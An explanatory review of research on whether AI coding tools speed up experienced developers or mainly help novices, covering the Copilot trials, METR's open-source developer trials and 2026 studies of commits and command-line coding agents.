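# Do AI coding tools speed up experienced developers or mainly help novices?

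## The Copilot trials of 2022 to 2024 and the case that novices gain most

AI coding tools use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write and edit software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used tool, as a preview in June 2021 and to the public a year later. Researchers disagree about who benefits from such tools. The first trials suggested that novices benefit most. In 2025, the research group METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, but several studies from 2026 found gains for senior developers.

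The trials of 2022 to 2024 tested autocomplete, or in Google's case a bundle of features that included it. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot was an autocomplete assistant that suggested the next lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Copilot CLI, carries out a whole task semi-autonomously, editing files and running commands.

Typing code is only one step in making software. A developer saves small changes as commits and periodically "builds" the program, which means compiling it to check for errors. When a piece of work is ready, the developer submits it as a pull request, a bundle of changes for colleagues to review. If the reviewers approve it, they merge it into the project, and it reaches users with the next release. A tool can speed up typing without speeding up the other steps, so the time a task takes, the number of pull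 requests and the amount of finished software can change at different rates.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts. The typical paper used about five. Even for "task completion time", some papers used direct measurements and others used answers on an agree-or-disagree scale. Findings based on developers' perceptions were positive more often than those based on objective measures (71% against 55%).

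"Experienced" is equally ambiguous. It can refer to rank, years at the company, familiarity with a particular repository, or practice with AI tools. A principal engineer who changed teams last week has high rank but almost no familiarity with the new team's repository. Of the 27 papers in the review that explicitly studied productivity, only six discussed developer experience in relation to their results. In those six, juniors mostly seemed to gain more. For seniors, Wittig and colleagues found smaller gains, no effect, losses, and in one case gains for experienced developers only.

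### Two timed tasks

The most striking early number comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The team, from Microsoft Research, GitHub and MIT, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022 and randomly chose which of them got Copilot. All of them had to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible, and were paid between $20 and $160, with more for faster work. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests.

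Programmers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. Completion time therefore changed by −56% (time with AI divided by time without, minus one, so negative means faster). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89% faster, but it excluded zero.

Only 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it finished, and the averages cover only those who finished. This could create a selection effect, because the people who finished may differ from those who didn't. Any such bias probably made Copilot look less helpful than it was, since the tool may have helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up.

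Peng and colleagues reported larger gains for programmers with fewer years of professional coding, for those who coded more hours a day, and for those aged 25 to 44. The evidence for the experience result is the weakest of the three. Each extra year of coding reduced the estimated time saved by about eight minutes, with a p-value of 0.063, just outside the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The regression tested eight characteristics on only 70 people. The sample also averaged six years of coding experience, so "less experienced" does not mean beginner. It is also a bit odd that older programmers and less experienced ones both gained more, since age and years of coding usually go together.

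The task is the bigger problem. Peng and colleagues asked for a "toy" server that only had to read a request as a string of text and return the right reply, without using a network. Participants did not have to understand existing code, fit in with a colleague's design or pass code review. Copilot was trained on public code from GitHub, which presumably contains many small web servers. The researchers cautioned that the benefit may vary across tasks and programming languages, and they did not examine code quality.

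Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google addressed this weakness in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, starting from the web-server exercise but choosing a task closer to everyday work. In the summer of 2024, they gave 96 full-time Google engineers an existing change of ten files and 474 lines. They asked the engineers to turn it into a service that logs messages from a made-up product, then update the tests and get them to pass. Half worked with three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a box for requests in plain English.

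Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. The raw difference is statistically significant (p=0.038). After adjusting for rank, daily coding hours and prior use of AI tools, the best estimate is 21% faster, but the confidence interval runs from about 40% faster to 3% slower and the p-value rises to 0.086. The 21% that people quote from this trial is therefore a reasonable but quite uncertain estimate of a modest speed-up.

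Paradis and colleagues had predicted that AI would help senior engineers more. Engineers took about 15% less time for each step up in rank, with or without AI. AI's estimated benefit was larger for the higher ranks, but the p-value of 0.706 means this is almost no evidence of a real difference. In their discussion, the researchers still suggest that seniors may gain more, because AI cannot yet close a skill gap on complex tasks. That may be true, but their data do not show it, and they say that detecting such differences would take a larger sample. All the engineers were also new to the code they were editing, so the trial could not test the effect of repository familiarity.

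### Three companies and 4,867 developers

A set exercise lasting a couple of hours is very different from a developer's regular work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed randomized trials that three companies ran on their own staff during normal work. Microsoft offered Copilot to half of about 1,700 developers from September 2022. Accenture offered it to about 60% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023, with training and nudges from managers. An unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer gave about 3,000 developers access in random order over several weeks. After exclusions, the analysis covered 4,867 developers.

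The main outcome was pull requests per week. Among developers who adopted Copilot because of the trial, these rose by 27% at Microsoft (standard error 12.9), 18% at Accenture (18.7) and 54% at the manufacturer (42.6). Only the Microsoft figure is statistically significant by itself. Cui and colleagues averaged the three, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and got 26.08% with a standard error of 10.3, or a 95% interval of very roughly 6% to 46%. Microsoft's estimate gets nearly two thirds of the weight, while the manufacturer's gets about 6%, even though it had the most developers. In the abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues added a warning that results vary across the experiments.

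The phrase "among developers who adopted" matters because many people who were offered the tool ignored it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the offered group signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 brought the figure to 42.5%. One can therefore measure either the effect of access, which is the average change among everyone offered the tool whether or not they used it, or the effect on adopters, which is the change among those who took it up because of the offer.

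The Microsoft figures show how to get from one to the other. Over the first 29 weeks, Cui and colleagues put the effect of access at 3.91% more pull requests. Suppose the offer changed nobody's output except by getting them to use Copilot. Then the whole 3.91% has to come from the extra adopters. Averaged over those weeks, adoption in the offered group exceeded adoption in the control group by about 0.18, or 18 percentage points, so:

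effect on adopters = effect of access ÷ adoption gap = 3.91% ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22%

The standard error grows by the same factor, from 3.83 to 22.02, which makes it about as large as the 22% estimate.

To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues also included later weeks and weighted each week by the adoption gap between the groups. The period around March 2023 therefore counts most, because many in the offered group had Copilot by then and the control group still did not. The weighting is sensible, since weeks in which both groups use the tool provide little information about its effect. But the headline result depends on it. Without the weights, the pooled gain is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, and is no longer significant.

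Accenture also began an earlier experiment in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. No usage data are available for the control group before October, so Cui and colleagues analysed the remaining 204 developers on the assumption that nobody in the control group had adopted Copilot before then. Pull requests among adopters fell by 39% (standard error 36.8), while commits rose by 43% (38.8). These estimates are too noisy to tell us much, but leaving out the only negative trial would look bad. Cui and colleagues report that including it lowers the pooled gain from 26.08% to 21.34%, with a standard error of 9.92.

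Pull requests may not be the right thing to count, because developers decide for themselves where one ends and the next begins. If Copilot makes code easier to write, developers might split a change that used to be one pull request into two, or pad it with unnecessary code. The count could then rise without the software getting any better.

Cui and colleagues reply that company norms keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable, and that they compare each developer with the same developer at other times. They also checked quality at Microsoft, where the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10% after adoption. They found no significant change in reviewers' comments, conflicts with other people's changes, or the time from submission to merging.

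The review data are decent evidence that adopters were not submitting a lot of bad code. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that adopters split their work into smaller pull requests, because reviewers presumably find those easier to approve. The commit counts slightly support that possibility. At Microsoft, adopters' pull requests rose by 27% and their commits by 18%, or about 7% fewer commits per pull request, although the standard errors are much too large to support a conclusion. At Accenture, which had no comparable review data, adopters ran 92% more builds and the share that compiled fell by 17%. They appear to have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked.

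### Do juniors gain more?

Only Microsoft supplied rank and hiring dates, so in these trials the claim that novices gain most rests on one company. Cui and colleagues split Microsoft's developers at the median three times, by rank, by tenure (the median was somewhere between two and four years) and by the number of pull requests they had produced before the trial. The table gives the percentage change in pull requests for each half, with the p-value for the difference between the halves.

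| Microsoft developers | Effect of access, first 29 weeks | Effect on adopters, weighted | Effect on adopters, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior / senior rank | +13 / −8 (p<0.01) | +40 / +7 (p=0.13) | +26 / −20 (p<0.01) |
| Short / long tenure | +15 / −5 (p<0.01) | +39 / +13 (p=0.21) | +31 / −18 (p<0.01) |
| Low / high prior output | +11 / −3 (p=0.01) | +33 / +24 (p=0.65) | +29 / −14 (p<0.01) |

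The middle column gives the estimates that Cui and colleagues prefer. Juniors gained 40% and seniors 7%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The effects of access to Copilot do differ significantly, but Cui and colleagues point out that these effects combine how many people in each group took up Copilot with how much it helped those who did. Juniors and newer hires were somewhat more likely to adopt it. By the end of the sample, 82% of short-tenure developers had tried it, against 72% of long-tenure developers, who also tended to drop it sooner.

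Low take-up cannot fully explain the seniors' results. If Copilot helped seniors, low take-up would shrink their gain towards zero but not turn it into a loss. Yet the seniors' estimate is −8, +7 or −20 depending on which weeks are included and how they are weighted, while the juniors' estimate is positive in every case. The finding that juniors at Microsoft gained is therefore fairly robust, but the effect on seniors is unknown.

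Even so, a study from China suggests that take-up matters a lot. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) matched programmers who used CodeFuse, a coding model that Ant Group introduced in September 2023, with comparable colleagues whose teams had not heard of it. The study was not randomized, and it measured output in lines of code, which are even easier to pad than pull requests. Users produced 55% more lines, and the gain was statistically significant mainly among junior staff. But seniors accepted the model's suggestions at the same rate as juniors. Gambacorta and colleagues concluded that the effect was smaller for seniors because they used the tool less often, not because it was less useful to them.

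### Skill compression and a counterexample

People readily believed that novices gain most from AI coding tools because the same pattern kept appearing outside programming. Economists call it skill compression when AI helps weaker workers more and so narrows the gap between them and stronger ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more, while the best agents barely sped up and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Agents who had the tool performed as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

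The proposed explanation is that the model learns the best workers' habits from examples and passes them on to everyone else. The best workers have little to learn from it because its advice is largely based on what they already do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this in the chat logs, where low-skill agents began to write more like high-skill ones. When the software went down, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from it rather than just copied its suggestions.

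Differences between workers also shrink when they copy an AI's output. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT on the second. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. It was lower with ChatGPT because most users submitted its text with few or no edits, and their grades were no better than those of raw ChatGPT output.

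*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) offers a simple model in which a worker can already solve a share x of the problems that come up, and AI can help with a fraction r of the rest. The gain is r(1 − x). If r is 0.4, a worker who can handle half the problems gets help with another 20%, and one who can handle nine tenths gets help with another 4%. The model also includes a burden on experts, who have to check the AI-assisted work and help fix its mistakes. In software, those experts are often the senior developers who review pull requests, and counting each person's own pull requests does not measure that burden.

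In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, the weakest customer service agents also improved most in speed and customer ratings. The top performers took longer to respond and got worse on both subjective and objective measures of quality.

AI does not always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger performers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave an AI business adviser to a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. On average, the trial detected no effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but Otis and colleagues found that they differed in which advice they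 chose to act on.

AI seems to narrow the gap between novices and experts only when its advice is good enough to use as given, or when users can quickly tell that it isn't. A support agent can send a suggested reply more or less unchanged, and the Upwork programmers could check their server with twelve tests. A shop owner in Nairobi has no such quick check for business advice. Much of programming falls between these cases, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong for the project, and spotting that takes someone who knows the project.

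## METR's trials of experienced open-source developers and the dispute over them

In the two timed trials at Upwork and Google, programmers wrote new code or edited code they had never seen. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested developers who knew their code very well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The repositories included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the repositories were about ten years old and had about 1.1 million lines of code.

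### How the 2025 trial worked

Each developer first listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. On 136 of the 246 completed tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked, including none. On the other 110, they could not use generative AI, even for autocomplete.

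Developers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they could not inflate the result by splitting up their work, which was a concern with the pull-request counts in the company trials. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so faster developers could not skew the comparison by being concentrated in one condition.

When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, chat and an early agent mode. METR gave them a Cursor subscription and a short live training session, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they actively worked on each task, including any fixes a reviewer asked for.

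### Slower by the clock, faster by feel

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

Going by these averages, a developer with a task that takes 60 minutes without AI would expect to finish it in about 46 minutes with AI, would actually take about 71, and would come away feeling that it had taken 48. The developers wrote down their own times, so they had not misread the clock. But they never did the same task twice, so at the end they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

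Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. METR gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI tools would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The trial's most useful finding may be the gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured speed, because so many claims about AI and productivity rely on self-reports. METR (2026) cites this gap as a reason to treat the answers to its own survey on AI use cautiously.

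The developers could roughly rank their tasks by how much AI would help, but they overestimated how much it would help overall. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

That mistake also helps explain how an optional tool could slow anyone down, because a developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using AI. Some may have noticed and not minded, since a few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

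Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, gave similar explanations in an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement. He thinks people overestimate the gains because going back and forth with an AI is more fun than working through a bug alone, and they remember the fun better than the time it took. He also described a sunk-cost problem. After 30 minutes of failing to get usable code from a model, a developer has to choose between trying for another 30 and admitting that the first 30 were wasted. He advises setting a limit of about ten minutes and then writing the function by hand.

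Anthony says AI sped him up, and he expected the other developers to have had the same experience. He worked on GPT-NeoX, and METR lists only one participant on that project, with five tasks in each condition. Ten tasks are far too few to establish one person's speed-up. Across the whole group, METR estimates that three quarters of developers were slower with AI.

### Why 19% and not 34%

If one simply divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, the slowdown is 34%. Part of the difference is bad luck in the coin flips. The tasks that ended up in the AI group were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

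log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The forecast is a proxy for difficulty. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the flip could not have influenced it. The estimated slowdown is exp(β) − 1, which is 19% when β is about 0.17.

But the correction for difficulty accounts for only part of the gap between 34% and 19%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced METR's result from its public data and separated the effect of the correction from the effect of the choice of average.

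| Slowdown on the same 246 tasks | Raw | Adjusted for forecast difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours per task | +34% | +24% |
| Proportional change, from log time | +23% | +19% |

The top row compares hours, so a few very long tasks can change it a lot. The bottom row compares proportional changes, which limits the influence of those tasks. Times with AI were more spread out, and a few tasks ran very long, so comparing hours shows a larger slowdown than developers saw on a typical task. Both adjusted figures are legitimate, but the 24% is more useful to a manager who pays for hours, while the 19% is closer to what happened on a typical task.

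The uncertainty matters more than the choice between them. With only 16 developers, the confidence interval depends on the statistical method. Lijo used one designed for small samples and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. One of the several methods METR tried also gave a somewhat wider interval. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large speed-ups that everyone expected, but weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers at all.

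The average also doesn't show how often AI helped, because each task was timed either with AI or without it, never both. Lijo shows the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### Where the time went

METR's staff and contractors labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, of which 84 hours were clean enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle more. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so the breakdown probably misses many of the tasks that went worst.

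Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found support for five, mixed or unclear evidence for ten, and evidence against six. The five were over-optimism about AI, high familiarity with the repository, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and knowledge about the project that nobody had written down.

Unreliable output is a plausible cause of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI before deleting everything and starting again by hand.

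The evidence on familiarity is more indirect. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated how often they had done that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew well. One developer had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when a developer saves a commit, and estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another said of maintaining a specialised part of the code, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

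These ratings measure experience with a type of task, not familiarity with the repository. Every participant knew their repository well, so METR had no newcomers to compare them with. The trial also lacked a good comparison for code size, because all the projects were fairly mature. The evidence that AI struggled with their complexity comes mainly from developers' own accounts. Both explanations are plausible, and they fit the larger gains that Peng and colleagues found on a small new program. But METR warns that the trial is too small to test many subgroups, and calls the analysis of causes speculative.

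### Objections and replies

Many readers suspected that the trial was flawed. Steve Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, examined the possible flaws and concluded that the slowdown was real. He was not fully independent, because he had early access to the study and gave METR feedback on it, but most of his arguments are easy to check.

Developers may have tried harder on the tasks without AI, to beat the AI, but Newman would expect that motivation to fade as the novelty wore off, and the slowdown persisted. In the labelled recordings, METR found three cases of forbidden AI use among 54 tasks, and developers did not use AI in only 16% of the tasks that allowed it. Newman points out that either problem would move the result towards zero, so neither could create a slowdown. Developers also left 13 tasks unfinished, but these were split almost evenly between the two conditions.

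The recordings support the developers' self-reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown is 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings.

A more serious objection from critics is that METR measured people learning a new tool, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR replied that developers with prior Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The average developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI, so the second check provides little evidence about the effect of long practice.

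The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed about 25% faster with AI, which critics emphasized. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had in fact used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI. Including both brings the estimated speed-up for heavy users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question. METR accepts that much more practice might produce a speed-up.

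Developers might also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast size of the task, although this was not statistically significant (p=0.16). If the extra lines were useful tests and features rather than padding, the slowdown partly reflects better work. But METR's researchers told Newman that they had compared the work by hand and noticed only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks also slowed down less than those who said it had not, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

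Newman also takes seriously the possibility that some developers overused AI because they were in a study about AI. Developers who said they were experimenting, or using as much AI as possible, accounted for 176 of the 246 tasks. Those who said they used AI as they normally would slowed down less, but did not speed up.

METR largely concedes that the repositories were unusual. They have strict rules for style, testing and documentation, and their maintainers already work fast. METR says its results are consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. It also says the trial does not rule out that AI speeds up most developers, that it helps in other kinds of work, that better use of the same tools would help, or that future models will speed up these same developers. METR had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for a task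 on these repositories, although it usually left out required tests or documentation.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable and that METR would have to measure productivity in other ways.

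The follow-up trial was larger but used almost the same design. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated the change in completion time at −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%).

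Both groups were therefore faster with AI, although METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", could easily be misread as a slowdown. Some posts overstated the result, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises them for claiming that new research had shown an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR did not present either figure as a reliable estimate.

The change between the trials is more interesting than either of the new estimates. Assuming the trials are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not just noise. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have liked AI more or less than the other six.

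The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Doing everything by hand takes 56 hours, and doing everything with AI takes 18.4, or 67% less. If the developer withholds the two big tasks, the trial includes only the other eight, and the measured reduction is 10%. The random assignment is still fair, but the result applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

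METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR thinks this contributed to the selection effects, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

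Coding agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers could do other work while an agent ran. If a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent and then works on something else for the 40 minutes it runs, the task could reasonably count as five minutes of work or as 45. Some participants told METR that they had trouble reporting their time for this reason.

METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. The missing developers and tasks are those for which expectations of AI were high. In the first trial, developers' expectations were wrong on average but roughly right about which tasks would benefit more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the new data, with a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers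 had forecast substantial savings. The withheld tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, but nobody knows by how much. METR says the bias is limited because selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

METR believes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. This more cautious assessment fits the evidence better than the claim in a METR progress report (2026) that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration".

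One of the alternatives METR proposed was to give everyone the same fixed task, and it has since piloted a version of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason developers had for not taking part, but the pilot therefore doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

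## Evidence from 2026 that senior developers gain too, and what novices learn

METR's trials could not compare experienced developers with beginners. Two large studies published in 2026 make that comparison using records of ordinary work. Both find gains for senior developers, but their results for juniors conflict.

### Thirty million commits to public code

Daniotti and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) estimated how much of the code in over 30 million GitHub commits to public Python projects was written by AI. The commits came from 160,097 developers in six countries. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its data end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents that came later.

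GitHub does not record which code a model wrote, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess. They started with functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, mainly in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the human versions from the AI ones. Given one human function and one AI function from the test data, it ranks the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

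It still makes mistakes, so the researchers had to correct for them. An earlier version of the paper, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), gives the formula:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 35% of all functions, including 90% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The estimated AI share is then (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or about 31%.

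By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed. The share was 37% for people who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced. To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared the work of about 100,000 US developers, each across different quarters. Developers who went from no AI code to 29% made 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers had no statistically significant change.

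In the 2025 version, the researchers noted that newcomers used AI more and reasoned that this would narrow the gap between junior and senior developers, other things being equal. That assumption did not hold, because the heaviest users gained least.

This seems to contradict the Copilot trials, in which Microsoft's juniors gained most, but the two groups of juniors are very different. Daniotti and colleagues measured experience as years since a person's first activity on GitHub, so someone who programmed at a bank for 20 years and opened an account in 2023 counts as a beginner. Their early-career group presumably also includes many students and hobbyists, whereas Microsoft's juniors had passed a hiring process and had colleagues to review their code.

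AI use also wasn't randomly assigned. Comparing developers with themselves over time removes differences between people, but not the effects of changes in their work. Someone who starts a new project may make more commits and also use more AI, because AI is good at new projects. The researchers found no significant link between flagged code and output before 2022, when nearly all flagged code had to be a false positive. That makes it less likely that classifier errors produced the result, but it doesn't rule out the influence of new projects. In the 2025 version, the researchers acknowledge that the design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

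Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* offers a more general explanation for why trials show larger gains for less skilled workers while economy-wide data show larger gains for more skilled ones. Outside trials, people choose whether to adopt AI, and skilled workers may be more likely to do so. That may be true elsewhere, but it fits these data badly because the newcomers used AI more.

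### Microsoft's command-line agents

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) analysed telemetry, the activity data that development tools record automatically, from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. The data showed directly who used the two agents studied, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study estimates what agents add to older AI tools.

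The main estimate covers engineers who used an agent in the week of January 5. A statistical model used the output of non-users to predict how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without agents. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and found no effect (−1.1%), which supports the estimate. The gain lasted through late April, when the data ended.

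But engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt an agent. If they tried one that week because they were about to start a lot of coding, the model's estimate of the agent's effect would wrongly include the extra pull requests from that work. The October check can't rule this out.

Engineers in the two lowest ranks at Microsoft had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, and those one rank above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. This is the reverse of the pattern in the company's 2022 Copilot trial. People in their first year at Microsoft did have 11% higher odds than those who had been there for 5 to 15 years, but a new hire can hold any rank. Colleagues' use of the tool mattered far more than rank or tenure. The odds roughly tripled when over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager were using it.

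Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks using an agent with their weeks without one. For mid-level engineers, using an agent three days a week was associated with 21% more merged pull requests. Junior engineers and senior managers had larger gains. The newest and longest-serving employees also gained more than those in the middle.

The figure for the newest employees is the least reliable, because new hires merge more pull requests as they settle in, with or without AI. The researchers advise caution about this result. They excluded anyone with less than six months at the company, but someone in month eight may still be settling in.

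Managers may present a similar problem. A senior manager who spends most weeks in meetings will probably open a coding agent only when there is code to write, and those weeks would show more merged pull requests even if the agent were useless. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the week-by-week results as associations because engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used agents most.

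All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, including Copilot CLI. Their results favor the company's own product, with a 25% gain in weeks with Copilot CLI against 11% with Claude Code. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suits the way Microsoft works.

### How seniors could gain

The usual explanation for novices' gains is that AI supplies knowledge they lack. Senior developers need that help less, so any large gain they see probably has another cause.

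Senior developers may gain because they can divide up work and judge the results. A developer in Microsoft's survey called the agents "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers", who can break a job into small pieces and check each one, but doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors are also quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

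Senior developers can also gain by doing several things at once. A principal-level developer at Microsoft said that a coding task often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and then several more to report errors, with 10 to 15 minutes per round. Ten rounds would take around two hours, but the developer spent the waiting time reviewing pull requests and design documents or sitting in meetings. Senior developers usually have more of this other work to do.

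Some evidence suggests that experienced people use agents differently. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of developers using Cursor. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), organizations that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar ones that did not. The share of changes that developers soon had to undo did not rise significantly. The comparison was small (24 organizations against eight) and not randomized.

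According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar also found that for each standard deviation of extra work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan before asking for code, which is a tiny difference. More experienced developers also accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post on the study. They may have given better instructions, or they may have been more willing to accept code without checking it carefully.

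Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while the other users did so 5% to 7% of the time.

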